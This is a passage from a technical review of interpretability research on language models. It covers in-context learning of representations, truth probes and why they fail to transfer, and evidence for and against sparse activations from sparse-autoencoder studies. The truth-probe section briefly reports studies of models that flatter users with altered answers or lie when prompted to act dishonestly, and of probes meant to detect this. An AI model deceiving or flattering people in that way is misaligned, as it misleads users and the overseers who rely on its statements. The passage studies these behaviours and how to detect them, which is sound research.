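Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) had earlier suggested that a prompt can rearrange a model's representations of ordinary words. They placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Without showing Llama-3.1-8B the grid, they gave it a long list of words from a random walk, in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model put most of its probability on neighbours of the current word, and the first two principal components of the words' average activations in layer 26 resembled the grid.

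Park and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the average vectors of neighbouring words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as evidence that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

The pre-existing meanings sometimes persisted. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring, the usual weekday circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order. The prompt had apparently added information in other directions without changing the meaning of the familiar ones.

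*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation for the grid. Previous-token heads are attention heads that copy information from each token to the next. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector picks up a little of all its neighbours' vectors. If all words start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and we add to each the average of its four neighbours' vectors, the cosine similarity of two adjacent words in the middle of the grid rises from 0 to 0.4. For diagonal neighbours in the middle, it rises only to 0.1. Applying one such step to random vectors was enough to produce a grid in the first two principal components.

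Induction heads, which look up what followed a word earlier in the text, can supply a valid next word without using a map. Switching off the top 32 induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid intact. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30% and disrupted the grid, whereas switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. The grid-like arrangement alone is therefore not sufficient to explain the model's predictions.

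The simpler account is incomplete because real attention heads transform what they copy, and the grid appears late in the text although previous-token heads work from the start. Park and colleagues also found that intervening on the principal components affected the model's predictions. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models can form such arrangements but still struggle to use them for other tasks. If "apple" keeps its own direction and only gains components from its neighbours, a fixed dictionary can describe the change.

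### Why probes fail in new contexts

In some layers, negating statements reverses the meaning of a truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reversal scores 0. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both.

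A direction for "this city and this country belong together" would explain the reversal. Its meaning stays the same, but it agrees with truth in affirmative statements and disagrees with it in negated ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this pattern in two models before fine-tuning. Probes trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations. After fine-tuning, the true ones scored higher, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations.

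At layer 7 of the Llama model, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a stable direction, which doesn't reverse. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the stable direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that an earlier account of truth as a two-dimensional subspace had described a temporary stage in the computation.

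Wording alone can also reverse a probe's predictions. A large first number makes "x is larger than y" more likely to be true and "x is smaller than y" less likely. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the first kind of statement, without a model's activations, and it scored 0% on the second kind. Published probes had scored 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. But wording doesn't explain every transfer result. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities had scored 96% and 99% on negated translations from Spanish, where a classifier using only the words scored 50%.

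Instructions can also change the direction a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. Some of the old probes failed sharply at particular layers, but others still worked. Directions for other properties also change with context. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) describes separate probes for agreement, one trained at each turn of a discussion, whose directions became more alike as the discussion went on. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona in the prompt.

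The angle between two probes can be misleading, however. Suppose the activations vary only in the first of two coordinates. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) then give the same readings up to a constant, although their cosine similarity is −0.98. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights the similarity by how the test activations vary. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the unweighted version. But it is the correlation between the two probes' readings, so it is almost a measure of transfer itself. The problem with unweighted angles also casts doubt on claims such as the one in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which attributes poor transfer to nearly perpendicular probes.

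Ying and colleagues tested truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on answers changed to please a user and on statements made after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person". After that prompt, a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the user's expectations. A probe trained on those statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

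With labels reversed in this way, a direction that always followed literal truth would score 0 between the two settings, and one that always followed the expected answer would score 1. The results lie between these extremes. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so a common direction existed despite the poor transfer between pairs. But adding a common direction to Llama-3.1-8B slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while adding most of the specific directions slightly increased it. The model may therefore not use the common direction, even though a probe can read it.

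### What flipped in the conversation

The flips have at least three possible explanations. The direction itself may change its meaning, as f does in the square example. It may always track something other than truth, such as what is true in the story being told. Or the probe may mix several stable features that agree in ordinary text but disagree when the model plays a role.

A direction for what the current text treats as true would help a model predict the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a small network trained on pairs of statements that are either both accurate or both random. If half the pairs are accurate and there are 100 possible answers, an accurate first statement raises the probability that the second is accurate from 50% to about 99%. The network learns a direction that carries this information forward. A probe for this direction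 would look like a truth probe, although the direction tracks how reliable the text is.

The transfer between fact and fiction also fits this explanation. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story, yet probes trained on real facts also work on statements like this. Context can also change a probe's reading without making the statement more or less true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context had a sizeable effect.

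A probe that reads a mixture of two features would explain the conversation results equally well. Let t be +1 or −1 for literal truth, and let s be +1 or −1 for whether the current speaker would assert the statement. Suppose the probe reads 0.4t + 0.6s. In neutral text t and s agree, so the reading is +1 or −1 and the probe classifies every statement correctly. A falsehood that the speaker asserts gives −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, which is on the "true" side, and a true statement that the speaker denies gives −0.2. Generic facts keep their normal readings because the speaker still accepts them. If the whole direction had changed sign, as in the square example, the readings for generic facts should have flipped too.

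Training on opposite day discourages the probe from using a signal that reverses when the model is told to answer wrongly. It doesn't exclude this mixture, because the model could use a different signal to represent what a character sincerely maintains.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) offers some evidence that sparse features are involved. A few autoencoder latents were strongly active under truthful instructions and nearly inactive under deceptive ones, or the reverse. But the researchers selected the latents that differed most, so these may detect the instruction and carry no information about whether a statement is true.

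The best attempt to separate truth from what a speaker would assert is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and varied both whether a statement is true today and whether the character would have accepted it. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin would have accepted it. Given only a prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every test, but the truth probe scored falsehoods the character would accept only slightly higher than those the character would reject. A separate probe for what the character would accept was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe. That angle is weak evidence by itself, but together these results suggest that the model can represent the two properties separately.

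It is not clear why these characters left the truth readings nearly intact while Lampinen and colleagues' conversations reversed them. The two studies used different models, and one set up the role with a prompt while the other used several turns of dialogue. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, but reading them in the model's own message made little difference.

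In the fine-tuning experiments, the result could depend on whether the probe was retrained. After a longer procedure called Open Character Training, a new probe gave lower scores to modern facts that the character's era would have rejected, but the original probe did not confirm the drop. Retraining can reveal a change that an old probe misses, but the new probe may also measure a slightly different property.

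To separate the three explanations, an experiment would test all four combinations of true or false and asserted or denied, in several conversations. If the original probe tracks what the speaker asserts, its readings should not depend on truth once assertion is held fixed. If it mixes truth with assertion, both should affect its readings, and a new probe trained on all four combinations should recover truth even in conversations withheld from training. If the direction for truth itself changes, new probes should work within each conversation, but no shared probe should work across them. The experiment would need to withhold whole conversations because a flexible probe could otherwise learn a separate rule for each one.

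Interventions would then have to show which direction the model uses. The reversed steering effect after the chakra conversation seems to favour a change in meaning, but a stable direction could also produce it. Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly at that point. If the steered direction represents "Yes" as the true answer and later layers reverse that answer, strengthening the direction would push the model towards "No". Researchers would need to change truth and assertion separately, and check the effect both on what the character says and on a task that depends on the real facts. Nobody has reported this full test on the conversations that produced the flips.

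## Direct tests of whether activations are sparse

Researchers can also test the sparse superposition hypothesis without first choosing a property to probe for, by measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs activation vectors and examining what it leaves out. The sparse and dense hypotheses predict different results in at least six such tests, but each test has a confound.

| Test | Prediction if activations are sparse | Prediction if activations are dense | One confound |
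|---|---|---|---|
| Fit compared with a Gaussian control of equal covariance | Real activations need far fewer atoms | Both need similar numbers of atoms | Any non-Gaussian shape can help a dictionary, including factors equal to +1 or −1 |
| Gain from a wider dictionary | Error keeps falling as rarer features get atoms | Error levels off well above zero | Extra atoms can also cover a curve or a dense cloud more finely |
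| Structure of the residual | Mostly rare features, which a wider dictionary picks up | A part that stays the same size at every width | Faulty training can also leave a constant error |
| Latents active on a large share of tokens | Few, and mostly artefacts of training | Many, and they come from the activations themselves | One busy latent may pool several sparse features |
| Agreement between training runs | The same atoms each time | Different atoms that span the same space | Training can end in different places even on sparse data |
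| Effect of removing the part a dictionary misses | Small once the dictionary is wide | Large at every width | The missing part also contains sparse features not yet learned |

A layer may also hold both a sparse code and a dense one, so evidence for a dense part does not rule out sparse features. Training runs that differ only in their random seed often learn different latents, but because of the confound in that row, this result fits either hypothesis.

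### The first direct test

Early studies judged dictionaries by whether people could describe their atoms, which is only weak evidence of whether the activations are sparse. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, instead looked for a score that would equal the number of active features if the data were sparse.

The obvious score is the number of non-zero strengths, but in their tests it came out too high. They preferred two others. The average coefficient norm divides the average sum of the strengths by the average largest strength. If every input had strengths of 1, 1 and 0.5, the score would be 2.5. The normalized loss also counts reconstruction error:

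(‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)) / (λ × largest strength)

with the numerator and the largest strength again averaged over inputs. When reconstruction is perfect, the two scores are equal.

Deng and colleagues tested the scores on artificial data made from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions, with strengths between 0 and 1 and a little noise. Both scores tracked the true level of sparsity up to a value of about 20 and then flattened. The scores can therefore detect a very sparse code but cannot reliably distinguish a moderately sparse one from a dense one.

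They also tried three kinds of data that are not sparse sums: a standard Gaussian, a Gaussian whose vectors had been rescaled to have a few extreme lengths, and vectors whose coordinates were each +1 or −1 at random. The third is the 12-factor code described earlier, but with 256 factors. Both scores clearly separated all three from the sparse data. The separation got worse when 20 features were active in only 64 dimensions. Deng and colleagues warn that it may also fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of many sparse features begin to look Gaussian.

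Deng and colleagues then measured the token embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token before it processes any context) of several small language models, including GPT-2, four versions of Google's BERT and three models trained on simple children's stories. The normalized loss was far below that of a standard Gaussian for every model, and the dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance. The three strongest atoms for "season" in GPT-2 seemed to stand for television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

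They tested every layer of the four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia. All layers appeared sparse, with sparsity highest in the embeddings, lower in the middle layers and higher again in the last layers. They interpret the scores as estimates of the number of active features, but note that this assumes the activations are sparse and linear in the first place.

### Why the control needs the same covariance

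Unlike samples from a standard Gaussian, language model activations vary more in some directions than in others. A dictionary can therefore use fewer atoms by concentrating on the directions that vary most, even if nothing in the data is sparse.

Suppose a layer of width 512 holds only ten independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, in ten perpendicular directions. All ten are non-zero on every input. A dictionary with two opposite atoms for each direction reconstructs the activations exactly. The ten coefficients add up to about 8.0 on average and the largest is about 1.9, so the average coefficient norm, which is the sum divided by the largest, is about 4. The norm is much higher for a standard Gaussian that fills all 512 dimensions, so a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the ten factors form a sparse code.

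A better control has the same mean μ and covariance Σ as the real activations. One draws a standard Gaussian vector g and computes

y = μ + Σ^½ g

where Σ^½ is the matrix that gives y the covariance Σ. The control has the same principal components as the activations, with the same variance along each. In the example, it would also score about 4 and expose the mistake. The three artificial controls of Deng and colleagues all had equal variance in every direction, so they could not do this.

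If real activations needed fewer atoms than a Gaussian control with the same covariance, their distribution would have some structure beyond its covariance, but that structure need not be sparse features. For example, twelve factors that each equal +1 or −1 have 4,096 possible combinations. A dictionary with one atom for each combination can represent any input with a single atom, whereas a Gaussian with the same covariance needs more atoms per input for an accurate fit.

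A second kind of control uses data constructed to be sparse, to measure how much error comes from the method itself. Shi and colleagues describe one by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained only about 67% of the variance when all features were equally frequent. An autoencoder's failure to explain a third of the variance in a language model's activations is therefore weak evidence of a dense code.

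However, random directions in 100 dimensions don't closely resemble a language model's activations. A more realistic test would use the atoms of an autoencoder trained on real activations. A researcher could combine these atoms, matching how often each is active on real text and which others it is active with, and then train a second autoencoder on the sums. If the second autoencoder left a much smaller residual than the first, faulty training alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

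### An error that levels off

If activations contain only sparse features, a wider dictionary should keep reducing reconstruction error by adding atoms for rarer features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), training autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The autoencoders keep only the k most active latents on each input, so the researchers could set the sparsity directly.

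The error fell as a power of the number of latents, m. But the formula fitted substantially better when the researchers added a term that does not depend on m. For GPT-4, they found

error = e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · m^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^(−0.085)

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation vector. The second term is the constant. The formula gives these values:

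| Active latents (k) | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

Allowing four times as many active latents lowers the constant by only 11%. At 16.8 million latents, the constant already accounts for most of the error.

The constant can't hold at every width, because a wide enough dictionary could have an atom for every vector. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, for which error falls so slowly with width that it looks constant over any practical range.

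Shi and colleagues used Gaussian data as a control. The error on this data fell roughly as m^(−0.04), where m is the dictionary width, compared with m^(−0.26) for the activations of GPT-2 small. A dictionary ten times as wide would thus remove about 9% of the error on the Gaussian data and 45% on the activations. This is good evidence that the activations are not simply a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions.

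It is weaker evidence of sparsity, because the control matched the activations in dimension but perhaps not in covariance. The error on a Gaussian also falls faster when its variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions. If D is the number of dimensions and k atoms are active, the smallest error any dictionary can reach falls roughly as

m^(−2k/(D − k))

This is because m atoms offer on the order of m^k subspaces, while the chance that any one of them leaves less than a share r of the vector is proportional to r^((D−k)/2) when r is small. The smallest share left over therefore scales as m^(−2k/(D−k)). For k = 32 active atoms and the D = 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the exponent is −0.09. For a Gaussian confined to 278 dimensions, it is −0.26, the same as for the real activations. Trained autoencoders fall short of this limit, but a control with the right covariance could close much of the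 gap.

Even a genuine gain from width can come either from finding rarer features or from covering a common curved feature more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) compares these two sources in a simple model where an autoencoder divides its latents among features to minimise its total loss. If each feature is a single direction, and the i-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), each new latent goes to the next most common feature and the loss falls as m^(−α), where m is the total number of latents. But if the loss on a common curved feature falls as n^(−β) with n latents, and β is smaller than α, most new latents go to that feature. The total loss then falls as m^(−β), which is also a power law, so a smooth curve does not show which of the two is happening.

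In one simulation with a single curved feature, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents in two Gemma autoencoders are active, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their formula. Their best evidence that it does not happen comes from artificial curved features that also varied in strength. Autoencoders used about two latents per dimension for these features and gained little from using more.

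### What the residual contains

If the error levels off, the residual should contain something that wider dictionaries don't capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residuals of public autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors, fitted a linear map from each vector x to its residual x − x̂, and tested the map on held-out vectors.

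The map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, averaged over coordinates, and it explained less for wider dictionaries. A second regression predicted the residual's squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. The residual is therefore far from independent noise.

The part of a dictionary's residual that can be predicted linearly from the activation vector x points to directions that the dictionary has missed, but it doesn't show whether they carry rare features or factors that are always active. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds everything except a component g, which makes up 20% of the variance. If g occupies dimensions that the rest of x doesn't use, a linear map recovers it perfectly in either case. If g instead spreads evenly over all dimensions and is uncorrelated with the rest, the best linear estimate of g is 0.2x, which explains only 20% of its variance. The unpredictable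 part of a residual could therefore come from a dense component that overlaps with everything else, but it could also come from encoding errors.

Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly the same size as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents did not change. The predictable part shrank. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the total unexplained share of variance was close to

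0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

which is 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The constant of 18.6% is almost the same as the 18.9% that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 with 60 active latents. The match may be a coincidence, since the models, layers and autoencoder designs all differ.

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features plus a dense term. According to Shi and colleagues, the proposal assumes that the dense term does not lie in any low-dimensional subspace. The assumption matters because an autoencoder could rebuild a ten-dimensional dense term from 20 atoms, two for each dimension, but would need far too many active latents to rebuild one that fills the whole layer. The regressions do not establish this assumption, since a residual of the same size and predictability could arise if the autoencoder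 had the wrong atoms.

When Engels and colleagues chose the strengths with an iterative search instead of the usual single pass, the nonlinear error fell only very slightly, so poor choices by the encoder are not the main cause. Wrong atoms remain a possible cause, as in the artificial data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. The nonlinear error fell by more when Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the outputs of autoencoders at earlier points in the model. At least some of it therefore comes from something that earlier dictionaries capture, which is evidence against the error being pure noise.

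Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the residual. These left unexplained 54% of the variance in the predictable part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the latents for the nonlinear part were harder to interpret. They conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. But the difference in fit is small and has the same confound as the comparison with a standard Gaussian. If the predictable part varies in fewer directions, it will be easier to reconstruct regardless of how many features it contains.

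Larger autoencoders also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A dense code that appears only in some contexts would explain this, but so would many sparse features being active on those tokens. If 200 features are active on a token and the autoencoder can use only 60, making it wider will not let it represent the other 140.

### Latents that are active much of the time

A dense term in a few dimensions should appear as latents active on a large share of tokens. Autoencoders do learn such latents, and some researchers have treated them as a flaw and added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something real. Some latents can meet this definition without the code being dense, since a dense code needs a large share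 of its variables to be active at once.

Many dense latents come in opposed pairs. A latent's strength can't be negative, so a variable that can be positive or negative needs a latent for each sign. Sun and colleagues measured this pairing by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their atoms. Exact opposites score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. Duplicate latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none.

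To find out whether dense latents are a by-product of training, they took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and set the activations to zero in the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then trained a new autoencoder on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not make dense latents disappear.

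If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared. The comparison would be more convincing if the two subspaces had contained the same amount of variance, since always-active latents probably account for more of it. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the subspace holds several sparse features, which a single frequently active latent combines. Sun and colleagues think this is true of some dense latents.

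They sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main topics is current | Steering shifts the model's continuation towards that topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing one pair makes the model's predictions less spread out |
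| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens they most promote or suppress share that letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | The word class predicts activity with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

It makes sense for some of these variables to always be active. Every token has a position, and a model must track how long a sentence has been going on to predict where it will end. The position latents are therefore close to the factors in the dense hypothesis.

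The nullspace latents also have an identifiable function. Before a model converts its last activation vector into predictions, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Adding to a direction that does not directly affect the predictions therefore shrinks the vector's other components, which makes the predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents, the predictions became more certain. The effect mostly disappeared when they held the rescaling fixed.

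The context-binding latents are dense and context-dependent. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and asked a second language model whether the continuation resembled passages where that latent was active. The second model could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may represent whatever topic is current, though the researchers can't rule out that they stand for something general and hard to describe.

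Dense latents seem to occupy a small part of the activation space. Layer 25 has 21 dense alphabet latents, which are 20% of its dense latents, so it has about 105 dense latents in total. If each is active on at least 10% of tokens, more than ten are active on an average token. But 105 latents span at most 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, and most other layers have fewer dense latents. The count is only a lower limit on dense structure, because autoencoders are trained under a limit on how many latents may be active, and a latent that is always on counts toward that limit on every token.

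The six kinds also cover less than half of the dense latents. Even where a subspace is dense, its individual latents may not match the variables the model uses. If those variables are always active together, any rotation of the axes can reconstruct the activations equally well, as with Gaussian factors.

### What a sparsity penalty suppresses

An autoencoder might describe activations with few latents because it has discarded the dense part. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove that this can happen even with a perfect dictionary. They were studying text in which a model reasons step by step, and they represent its activation vector as

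x = a·v + b·g

The vector v is the direction of a simple cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears in such text. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. We take g to be Gaussian, spread evenly over D dimensions perpendicular to v, with an expected squared length of 1. The dictionary contains v and one atom for each of the D dimensions, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct x exactly.

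With the usual L1 penalty, the best strength for each atom is the coordinate of x along it, moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the coordinate is smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate and survives almost intact. The rest consists of many small coordinates, and nearly all of them fall below the threshold when D is large. If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length at every D. The other component keeps much less:

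| Dimensions (D) | Typical size of a coordinate | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% |

Both components have the same total variance throughout, so the loss depends only on how widely the variance is spread. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length kept from the spread-out component shrinks exponentially as D grows, and give a similar theorem for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents. A small number of active latents is therefore poor evidence against a dense component, since such a component would end up in the residual.

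The theorem describes an idealised case. A real dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, and some of them could represent common combinations, which would capture part of the spread-out component. Ma and colleagues present the theorem to motivate their experiments, not to model how autoencoders train.

The experiments tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote passages that activated them but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning passages so that the latents stopped being active. No latent passed all the tests for tracking reasoning itself, and steering with a few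 of the latents barely changed the model's results on benchmarks.

These results agree with the theorem but don't show that the model stores reasoning densely. The researchers scored each latent by its highest activity anywhere in a passage, which favours latents that respond strongly to a single word. Reasoning might also be a process spread over many tokens and layers, with no variable for it in any one activation vector. A more direct test would be to check whether the residual contains information about the reasoning that the latents don't.

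### Variance and behaviour

Most of these measurements are shares of variance, and variance is an unreliable guide to what affects a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

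Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in their study of a possible "global workspace" in language models, which Shi and colleagues also review. They calculated a direction for every token in the vocabulary, based on how strongly a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. They then approximated vectors for particular concepts, each as a sparse sum of 16 of these directions. The sums captured a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in the concept vectors.

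When the researchers replaced this small component with the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in 5% of trials. A sparse component can therefore control a model's output while accounting for little of the variance. But the test favours that component, because the researchers chose its directions for their effect on output words and then scored output words. The remainder could still matter for computations that the task did not measure. The study used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

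Researchers can also measure what a dictionary misses by how much prediction loss rises when its reconstruction replaces the original activations, as Vompa did, but the result can look very good or very poor depending on the baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when measured against setting the activations to zero. But zeroing a layer harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

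Engels and colleagues left out each of the two parts of the residual separately and found that each omission raised the prediction loss in proportion to the part's size. The part that wider dictionaries fail to shrink therefore affects the model's predictions as much as its size would suggest. If it were noise that later layers ignore, leaving it out should have had little effect.

Part of the damage may come from pushing activations to unusual values. In 2024 Gurnee found that autoencoder reconstruction errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up studies, this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Reconstruction errors thus seem to do about as much harm as ordinary variation in the activations, as we would expect if the errors contain real information, whether sparse or dense.

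Residuals also carry much of the influence of a model's input on its output. Ameisen and colleagues traced this influence in an 18-layer model, using a dictionary of 10 million latents that spans several layers. Shi and colleagues calculate from the published scores that 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through residuals. When each layer had its own dictionary, with the same total number of latents, the figure was 63%. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residuals severely disrupted a circuit built from latents. Neither experiment distinguished a dense component from sparse features that the dictionary had not yet learned.

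## What the failures of sparse autoencoders show

Much of the doubt about the sparse hypothesis comes from the failures of sparse autoencoders, which can split one concept into many latents, miss obvious examples of it, and learn different latents when the dictionary size or random seed changes. Such a failure is evidence against the hypothesis only if it is more likely with dense activations than with sparse ones. It helps to check whether the same failure occurs on artificial data built from sparse features.

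### Splitting

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give an example where splitting goes much too far. Their data form two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Ideally, an autoencoder would learn one latent per cloud, and an autoencoder with only two latents does so over a range of sparsity penalties. But they also built a dictionary of 1,000 latents without any training, by sampling its directions from the data distribution and tuning only a common scale. Its total loss, reconstruction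 error plus sparsity penalty, was competitive with that of the best two-latent solution at every penalty they tried. Large autoencoders they trained on the same data also used many latents.

This happens because most of the variance is noise. Each cloud varies with variance 1 in all 100 dimensions, and the distance between the centres adds only 4, for a total of 104. Two atoms along μ and −μ can reconstruct at most 5 of those 104 units, or about 5%. The other 95% is dense Gaussian variation, and a large dictionary lowers its loss by covering some of it, so splitting in this example is a sign of dense structure.

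Splitting also occurs without dense structure when a broad concept contains narrower ones. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning inevitably splits such hierarchies, so we can't infer from the split base64 latent whether the network represents base64 as one thing or three.

An autoencoder can also learn the wrong atoms from sparse data if it uses too many at once. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model to represent 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The model kept 22 features and dropped the rest. Autoencoders with 128 latents, four of them active per input, found a close match for all 22. With 13 active, they found a match for only 11% of the features, although their reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability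 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 artificial features. Recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. The right number of active latents for a language model is unknown, and reconstruction error can't be used to find it.

### Absorption

A latent for a general concept can also fail to activate on some examples of that concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a latent that activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activates instead. They call this absorption because the specific latent has taken over part of the general latent's function.

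Two features are enough to derive absorption. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "is the word short", and let the two directions be perpendicular with length 1. The second feature never occurs without the first, so the only possible activation vectors are 0, f₁ and f₁ + f₂. One solution gives each feature its own atom. The absorbed solution replaces the second atom with (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and its encoder switches the first latent off whenever f₂ is present.

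| Input | Probability | L1 cost, separate atoms | L1 cost, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.05 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty and therefore a lower total loss. The probabilities match those in a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues.

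Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the atom for "short" contains a share δ of f₁, so that it points along f₂ + δf₁, and the first latent has strength 1 − δ when both features are present. Chanin and colleagues let the second atom grow longer as δ rises, and find an average cost of

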